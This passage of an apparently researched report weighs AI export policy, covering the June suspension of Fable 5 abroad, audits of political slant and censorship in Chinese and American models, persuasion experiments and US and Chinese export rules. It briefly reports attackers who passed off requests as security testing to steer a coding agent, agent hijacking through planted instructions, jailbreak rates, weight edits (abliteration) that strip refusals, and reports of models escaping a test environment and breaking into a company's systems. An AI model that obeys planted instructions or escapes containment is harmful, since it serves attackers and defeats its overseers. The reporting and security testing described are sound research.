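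Most of the other evidence for switching consists of predictions. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called the ban "a great move for China" in Fortune (2026) four days after the order. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argued that countries might choose Chinese AI to avoid the risk of being cut off. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, went further and wrote that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources", but gave no figure. The June traffic best fits the forecast of the analyst Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would add GLM-5.2 as one option among several.

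No company or ministry appears to have publicly named a contract that it moved because of the order. The American start-up Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek that month, but it cited cost as the reason.

### Reactions in allied countries

The French president gave the sharpest public response of any foreign leader. Woodward and Rogoyski recount his warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Lutnick's first letter made no exception for allies, and the exemptions he granted two weeks later went mainly to American organisations. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute fell under the same ban as everyone else abroad, although the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

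Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, pointed out that the administration was contradicting itself by barring Britons from the best American models while it was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to the Commerce Department asking what the order meant for American competitiveness.

Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian technology company, has agreed with Anthropic to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. If an order like the one in June covered all Claude models, those employees would lose access the same day. The original order left the older models available, so such a firm would have lost access only to the newer ones.

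Buying Chinese models only partly addresses this worry. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China has its own export controls and could restrict later models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

### From July to December

Use of American models recovered, at least by volume. On OpenRouter, American developers received about 8 trillion input tokens in the week before Fable 5's release. In the last full week of November, American models in the platform's top nine alone handled nearly 14 trillion tokens. Unlike the November figure, the June figure leaves out the models' answers, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of three quarters.

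The American share of tokens on OpenRouter almost certainly fell, from 33% in early June to between 6% and 34% in late November, depending on who made the models outside the top nine. The order is a poor explanation for the fall. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* dates the start of the surge in Chinese open models to March, three months before Lutnick's letter, and a single cheap DeepSeek model carried 40% of the platform's traffic in November. The shift looks like a response to price. OpenRouter's figures also include American customers, so even a precise share would leave foreign demand uncertain.

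The shutdown did not do the damage to Anthropic that some expected. In November the company completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, although Kahn had written just after the shutdown that it might make investors less keen on the planned listing.

As of early December, no government appears to have announced that it cancelled a purchase of American models or moved it elsewhere because of the order. This should reassure Washington only a little, because public procurement often takes longer than six months and security agencies seldom publish what they buy.

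### Did the order buy time, and at what price?

Supporters of the order can point to a precedent. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By passing the campaign off as defensive security testing, the attackers got the model to carry out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Amazon's researchers had also found that Fable 5 would search for vulnerabilities when the request looked like ordinary maintenance. An official who remembered the 2025 campaign had reason to take that finding seriously, even if the particular flaws were minor.

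How long the order delayed adversaries depends on which capability it withheld. At the rate Commey assumed for capable adversaries, the chance of finding a substitute within 18 days is about 5%, so withholding a unique capability would have delayed nearly all of them for the full 18 days. But if Kimi K2.7 could already do the task Amazon had demonstrated, as Anthropic maintained, the order caused no delay for that task. Mythos 5 had rare abilities, but only trusted partners had access to it, so the suspension mostly took it away from defenders.

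The order may also have interrupted distillation by Chinese laboratories. AI Central argues that the order cut them off from Claude just as the model reached its most capable generation. Any interruption was short, since a laboratory using disguised accounts could return on 1 July, and it could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

The order's lasting security benefit is the new classifier and the closer testing that Anthropic agreed to. The public record doesn't show whether a private warning would have achieved the same result. Anthropic had been working with the government for weeks and might have accepted both measures, but it might have moved more slowly without an order that stopped sales.

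Critics, however, charge that the order taught allies to hedge. The French president's warning supports this charge, as does the advice companies received. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended that buyers add export-control reviews to their purchasing, and that the software company TrueFoundry warned against relying on one model from one provider. The lack of visible switching does not refute the charge, because a ministry can sign a standby contract with a second supplier and still send all its daily work to Claude.

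On balance, the criticism of the order looks stronger than the defence. The order gained at most 18 days, and probably much less for the task that prompted it, while every foreign government learned that its access could end on a Friday evening without notice. An order limited to the countries of concern that Lutnick cited would have alarmed allies less. But Anthropic already barred customers in China, and Lutnick may have feared that hostile users would pose as customers in other countries.

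The episode is much better evidence of the power to order a withdrawal than of the damage one would do. Fable 5 was three days old, and its supplier kept selling a model that was nearly as good for most work. If the order had covered every Claude model after a year of use, hospitals and ministries would have had to move to OpenAI, Google or an open model within days, and the June figures are not a reliable guide to how many would have chosen each. Buyers would also be better prepared for a second suspension. Some would switch in an afternoon to a fallback they had already tested, and more buyers might decide not to come back.

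## Experiments and audits: do foreign models sway or endanger their users?

A supplier state could gain influence abroad without threatening to withdraw a model if the model's answers changed what foreign users believe. To test this, researchers compare how models from different countries answer the same political questions, and run randomised experiments to see whether talking with a model changes people's opinions. Government institutes separately test whether foreign models leave their users open to attack.

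### The same questions, put to different models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that China's government is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. The American models refused at most 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

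China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the obvious explanation for the refusals, since they prohibit content that undermines "national unity and social stability". The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, and ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the rules took effect. But Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM's university origins might also explain why it refused less.

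Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a sharper test by changing only the place names in each request. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in the invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities. The models also refused to help organise government supporters more often than they refused to help express support for the government (54% versus 24%), which fits the theory that Chinese censors fear collective action more than criticism. American models showed a weaker version of the pattern, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

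Most foreign users would therefore meet these refusals only when they ask about China. The language of the question also matters. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found that developers mostly tailor censorship to their home audience. These findings are more reassuring for a ministry in Peru than for Chinese speakers in Singapore or Taiwan.

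Two audits suggest that the slant can reach other audiences. CEPA describes one that tested six models with seven questions about the war in Ukraine, too few to give a reliable rate. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time in English and Mandarin. The prompts dealt with false claims that Beijing promotes, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

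Counting refusals also misses subtler slant. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of Chinese models' answers to political questions asked in Chinese deflected the request, for instance by pointing to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reviewed 128 Chinese-language answers by hand and found party framing in 94% of Qwen's and 78% of DeepSeek's.

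American models also have political leanings. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how positive each description was. The results differed by the model's home region and by language, and American models differed from one another on progressive values. Foreign governments can also influence American models through training data. A Nature study described in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* found that adding Chinese state-scripted media to a model's training data changed its political answers more than adding other Chinese text did. State media make up a large share of the available text in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

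Slanted advice to officials could affect stability more directly than slanted accounts of history. The Washington think tank CSIS tests models on decisions about deterrence, crises, alliances and intervention. Its *Hawkish AI?* reports that DeepSeek-V3 tended towards escalatory recommendations, as other Chinese models had. A foreign ministry that used such a model to draft options in a crisis might get more aggressive ones, but the benchmark can't show whether officials would follow them.

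### Does the slant survive in open weights?

An importer that downloads a Chinese model can change it, and many people download versions that others have already changed. A popular method, abliteration, edits the weights to remove the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested whether such "uncensored" versions also lose their political slant. Ko compared two models with their abliterated copies on statements about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, in English, Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China).

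Abliteration removed every refusal about 1989 from Alibaba's Qwen and raised its score by 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's position). The edited model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic in all three versions of the text. A four-sentence instruction placed before each conversation worked far better, raising the edited model's score to at least 0.93.

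The other model in the test, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, is American. It affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 when Ko wrote the sentence in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Ko also searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text. Training data could therefore explain much of the effect, though the study doesn't establish this. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers against Taiwan's constitutional position, so the scale starts from a political position, but the gap between scripts doesn't depend on which position is right.

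DeepSeek's R1 is censored both by filters on the company's app and website, which disappear when somebody else runs the model, and within the model itself. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that the model censored, and found that the behaviour passes, imperfectly, to models distilled from R1. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes variants that other groups retrained or edited to answer sensitive questions while keeping most of R1's ability, and concludes that the censorship is a substantial but partly editable part of the model. National models built on Chinese weights, such as Rakuten's in Japan, could inherit some of it. Their developers can probably remove most of the censorship that matters to them, provided they test in their users' own languages and don't assume a model is neutral because it has stopped refusing to answer.

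### How far a conversation moves opinion

The largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had British adults discuss political issues with a model and rate their agreement with a statement before and after. Nearly 77,000 people took part, across more than 700 topics and 19 models. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more persuasive than a written message from the same model, which implies an effect of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message.

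Chatbots also changed voters' views of candidates. In experiments published in Nature, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The effect was about 10 points in experiments around the Canadian and Polish elections. The Spokesman-Review reports that roughly one in ten voters there said they had switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

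Three follow-ups measured how much of an effect lasts. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested whether a five-minute chat with a bot playing a supporter of the other party made Americans feel warmer towards that party. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months.

| What the conversation was about | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
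|---|---|---|---|
| British political issues (GPT-4o) | about 10 points | one month | 36% to 42% |
| Feelings towards the other American party | 9.75 points | one week | about 21% |
| Attitudes, in the contest between AI and expert humans | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | about 14% |

The studies used different topics and measures, so the results in the table don't form a single decay curve. They do suggest that most of the change from one conversation fades within months. The effect of human persuaders didn't last any better, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4.

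*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also had sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, neither the AI's effect nor that of professional canvassers was still detectable when people got a new chance to donate about four and a half months after a fundraising conversation.

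### Opinions about a foreign country

Few of these experiments touched on foreign affairs. The British study's topics included relations with Vladimir Putin's Russia, and *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk with chatbots about American defence spending. None appears to have tested whether talking with a Chinese model improves a foreign user's opinion of China, as advocates of soft power expect.

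The closest experiment is in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds. Half read that an American company had made it, and half that a Chinese company had. All of them actually talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

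Opinions moved substantially in both groups, and the label made no reliable difference, although participants told that the model was Chinese trusted its intentions less beforehand. Requiring labels on foreign models may therefore do little to protect users. However, the invented company had no stated link to the Chinese government, and the model did not argue in China's favor. People might resist a "Chinese" chatbot more when it defends Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

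An experiment with videos offers a design that could settle whether Chinese chatbots sway their users. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) randomly assigned Americans to watch real TikTok videos from Chinese state media, videos from pro-China influencers or unrelated videos. It measured their opinion of China, its economy and its political system, and invited them to sign a petition commemorating Tiananmen. It also cites a survey in 19 countries in which watching CGTN, China's international broadcaster, shifted attitudes towards China. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a Chinese chatbot in place of the videos.

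Even a clear effect in an experiment might not appear in daily life. The experimenters instructed their models to persuade, while an ordinary chatbot mostly answers what people ask. They also paid people to discuss politics, which a programmer who uses DeepSeek to fix code may never mention. Participants gave their opinions right after hearing one side, but in daily life they would also hear from friends, newspapers and perhaps a second chatbot. The experiments could also understate the effect, because none lasted long enough to capture years of small nudges from a model that a person consults every day.

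### Security tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on their users' passwords.

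CAISI also tested jailbreaking, or wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This weakness endangers other people more than it does the user.

Results for later Chinese models varied. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against Zhipu's model. It resisted automated attacks longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and likewise found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive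 operations.

CAISI regards its safeguard results for open weights as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who runs the model can remove the safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results don't cover what happens to data that users send to a Chinese company. DeepSeek stores personal data in China, according to its privacy policy.

American models can also endanger others. In July 2026 OpenAI's research models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a month later a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models. If so, importers gain more security from limiting what any agent can access than from choosing which country supplies it.

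### The evaluator's interest in the result

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results by saying they show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The licensing order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone, gave foreign buyers the same reason to distrust American AI.

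An evaluator's choice of comparison can change its headline finding. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, based on one American model that performed about as well for 35% less. In 2026 AISI, the British institute, compared a newer DeepSeek model with Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50. Both findings can be true because they concern different models and tasks, but a buyer who read only the first would misjudge current prices.

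CAISI's political findings are more credible because they agree in direction with those of the university audits. The hijacking figures are harder to check because CAISI's benchmark is private. GLM-5.2's result was relatively good for a Chinese model, which also supports CAISI's credibility.

Governments can also choose what their audits leave out. The White House's AI plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, but the GLM-5.2 assessment covers only capability, security and safeguards. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on content manipulation. Khanna has a partisan interest in the complaint. Whatever CAISI's reasons, outsiders lose a consistent record that could show whether the models' slant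 is growing.

### Censorship has not put buyers off

When Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot in 2023, many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that it has mattered little since. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use models for questions such as where a customer's order is, and seldom ask about Tiananmen. Users on DeepSeek's forum mocked people who kept testing the model with political questions. American companies' heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter supports the same conclusion.

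Buyers who do mind the censorship or worry about their data have alternatives. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity released a version that it said was free of political censorship. Amazon offers R1 on its own cloud and told ChinaFile that it does not share customers' data with the developers of the models it hosts.

This evidence comes from people who chose Chinese models or talk about them online, so it leaves out those who quietly chose something else. Several governments have banned DeepSeek from official devices, mostly citing data and security concerns. Fear of Chinese access to data therefore seems to deter more institutional buyers than one-sided answers do.

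ChinaFile reports that users object when OpenAI's chatbot declines harmless requests, such as summarising a novel that mentions suicide. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago calls the comparison between American restrictions and Chinese censorship a false equivalence, because American restrictions mostly concern safety and are open to public debate, while the Chinese state imposes its restrictions and allows no appeal. Wang also argues that censored training data can damage a model's answers on other subjects. Science test scores show little sign of this. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8% on a set of graduate-level questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.9%.

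The American position on data is weaker than Wang's argument might suggest. Hosted American models send foreign users' requests to companies under American law, while a ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own machines need not send its requests to anyone. A government that worries more about foreign spying than about a model's answers on Taiwan could reasonably prefer the Chinese model.

### From one user to a whole country

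The experiments measure persuasion of individual users, which might barely change a country's average opinion. As a rough calculation, suppose 2% of a country's working-age people use DeepSeek, and each has one conversation in which the model persuades as well as GPT-4o did in Britain. Their opinions would move by 10 points at first, and about 4 points of that shift would remain after a month. The average across the working-age population would move by 0.2 points, of which 0.08 would remain, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

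That calculation could be far too low if users talk to the model every day, pass its answers on to others, or include journalists, teachers and officials. It could also be too high, because most DeepSeek users never discuss politics with it and the slant is weak in most languages. Beijing may still intend to use the channel. Khanna's letter cites the editor of the Communist Party's main journal as saying that AI is becoming a tool for taking the party's message directly to foreign audiences.

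Researchers could replace the guesswork with a field experiment. They could give randomly chosen people in an importing country several months of free access to either a Chinese or an American model, to use as they like, and then ask what they think of both supplier states. The sample would need to be large because the effect per person is probably small. Even a clear shift in opinion might not change what the country's government does, since governments in many of the places where DeepSeek is most popular answer to voters only weakly or not at all.

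## Policy records of the exporters: the United States and China

Orders, licensing rules and press releases are good evidence of what officials want from AI exports, which legal tools they chose and how much money they set aside. They are weak evidence of results, because governments usually announce programmes long before any foreign government buys anything through them.

### Three American strategies

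Sam Winter-Levy's article for the Carnegie Endowment sorts American opinion on AI exports into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage.

Under a policy of control, Washington would share its best technology with only a few countries. These would probably include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and allies with key roles in the chip industry, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would be excluded. Many national security officials favour this approach. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who asked in a 2024 memo whether Americans wanted "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" to control the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project.

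Supporters of diffusion include chipmakers, Meta and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They fear losing buyers to China and point to past export controls that hurt the country that imposed them. During the Industrial Revolution, British limits on exports of textile machinery mainly shrank the market for British firms. American limits on satellite exports may have helped foreign competitors.

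Supporters of using AI access as leverage disagree about what to ask for in return. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask only for safety and security measures, such as incident reports and protection for model weights. Others would also ask for votes at the United Nations, military bases or a break with Huawei. But bargaining takes time. Microsoft complained about the long wait for licences for its partnership with G42, which had reportedly already sold its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment. According to Emirati sources, Chinese officials cited the delay as proof that Washington was an unreliable partner.

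The choice between restricting AI exports and promoting them depends largely on how fast policymakers expect AI to progress. If a breakthrough within a few years could give one country a decisive advantage, delaying rivals by even a few months is worth losing many sales. If AI will spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, the country that uses it most widely will benefit most, and a short delay achieves little. U.S. leverage over buyers depends less on the pace of progress than on how long they will lack a good Chinese alternative.

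### From the Diffusion Rule to an export programme

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration tried to manage the spread of AI chips worldwide. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. It sorted countries into three tiers:

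- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India, Brazil, the Gulf states and Poland, faced a basic cap of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A government that aligned its export controls and security rules with Washington's could double its cap.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.

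The rule therefore combined control with some leverage. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company could have avoided this requirement by publishing its model's weights, since published weights needed no licence. Foreign customers could also have kept using hosted models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports the official reasons, that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal repeal, including that of the control on model weights, to 19 November 2026. Between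 those dates, the government went further than the rule had, using a letter to a single company to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of the whole AI stack. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* lists its aims as promoting American standards, maintaining technological dominance and reducing the world's reliance on "systems from adversarial nations". The order offered loans, guarantees and technical assistance for export packages selected under it.

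The resulting American AI Exports Program opened for applications on 1 April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), each group of companies had to offer five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications by the deadline. The Commerce Department selected the first 33 groups on 16 November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that 19 companies lead these groups. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that want to bid for a single foreign deal. These groups need to offer only the layers the deal requires.

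Selected groups get help from American diplomats, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal loans. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the government's Export-Import Bank started an AI financing initiative in May. Selection guarantees neither an export contract nor a loan. The 33 selections therefore show which companies Washington wants to help, but not whether any foreign government has bought more American AI.

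Even sales would be hard to credit to the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should use it for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that Salesforce, one of the selected companies, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If another government signs up next year, Salesforce might have won that customer without the programme's help. A fair test would compare the foreign sales of selected companies with those of similar applicants that Commerce turned down.

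By November the Commerce Department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". People who expect very powerful AI soon tend to favour control, but this administration uses their vocabulary to promote sales. The name may be just marketing. Officials may also believe that progress will be fast but that they can limit the risk by choosing buyers and attaching conditions. That approach would be closer to leverage than to pure diffusion.

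### Chips for Qatar, and rules on who may rent them

The United States used access to chips as leverage in a deal with Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Washington agreed on 23 November to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. In return, Qatar accepted requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks. The allowance for QAI alone is twice the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the country.

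These conditions resemble the narrow security terms that Heim and O'Keefe proposed. The department also mentioned an economic partnership from May 2025, worth at least $1.2 trillion, but did not present it as a condition of the chip sales. The announcement shows that Washington set terms and Qatar agreed to them, but not how many chips Qatar will buy or whether American inspectors will detect a breach.

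In the week before the Qatar deal, Washington tightened its controls on other countries. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but many rented time on them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as American controls tightened.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips,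 a 2022 design. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep those customers.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. A Malaysian cloud firm that wants chips must therefore apply to Washington, while an American competitor building there only needs its supplier to file reports. This makes local customers more likely to rent from the American firm, which gives Washington more control over their access. The rule also makes the export programme's faster licence reviews more valuable, because more countries now need licences.

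The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. WilmerHale also doubts that the bureau had the authority to issue all of the rule, because the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access that has not passed. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule, though companies must follow it in the meantime.

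### Should Washington ban Chinese models?

The United States also imports Chinese open-weight models, and American officials have debated for more than a year whether to restrict them. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on Axios' reporting, the Commerce Department considered in 2025 adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to supply them. Officials reopened the question after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, but leaned towards procurement limits and security warnings.

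Adding a laboratory to the Entity List would not by itself stop Americans from using its published models. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Hugging Face's staff ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines that July. The listing can still make it harder for Zhipu to get the chips for its next model.

By mid-October the U.S. government had not listed any laboratory for distilling American models, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. They wanted to discourage the use of these models without angering American businesses or Beijing, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. The plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.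 Airbnb replied that most of its AI runs on American models and that approved American providers host the Chinese ones.

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China make the fullest case for restrictions in a joint report published on 20 November. They compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen also found Chinese models inside well-known American products. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model.

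Even these critics proposed barring Chinese models only from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to fund American open models, which is an aim of a bill that Congress advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The Huawei comparison is weak for companies that only rent a Chinese model. It is more persuasive when someone has adapted and renamed the model and built it into other products, because customers may not know it is there. The chairmen also warn about cyberattacks. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The US government's standards agency, which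 includes CAISI, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. But banning it from federal offices would not stop an attacker who has already downloaded it.

### Open models as Chinese diplomacy

China's government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan endorses open-source cooperation, offers developing countries help with infrastructure and training, and gives the United Nations a central role in AI rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed creating a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference.

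A year later, China took the offer to a UN summit on AI in Geneva. Semafor reports that Trump administration officials and the heads of the leading American laboratories stayed away, while a large Chinese delegation spent four days there. In a side room, Chinese officials and executives pitched open models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries. Semafor calls this "token diplomacy", with China supplying AI tokens as it once supplied ports and railways through the Belt and Road programme.

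About a week later, Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai in favour of open-source AI and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He also pledged to help align rules and technical standards through the new organisation, which has 29 member countries. The United States has not joined and leads its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to reduce members' reliance on China.

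Twenty-nine governments joined a Chinese-led body, but joining required little of them and doesn't show that any of them chose a Chinese model as a result. Semafor quotes Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology, saying that China's AI diplomacy efforts "don't have much substance". DeepSeek and Moonshot have probably done more to extend China's reach than its diplomats have.

The U.S. House committees see a Chinese plan to create dependence. They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The instruction is good evidence of what the government wants, but the researchers' description shows only what some people at a state institution think. Open weights are also poorly suited to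 binding customers.

The committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help Chinese laboratories survive heavy losses. Such support could keep a supplier in business while it builds a market. It does not prove that officials decide which models a company publishes, since companies also have commercial reasons to publish.

### Beijing's draft export controls

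On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China proposed restricting exports of some of the models it had been promoting. The draft adds 40 technologies to a national export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements. A company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

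- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world on a public measure of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

No Chinese model had passed the first test by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the amount it requires. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third test is vague and could cover almost any leading Chinese model, because rankings differ and ministry officials could choose among them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly in terms of national security. If that condition applies, the restriction would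 be narrower than the three tests suggest.

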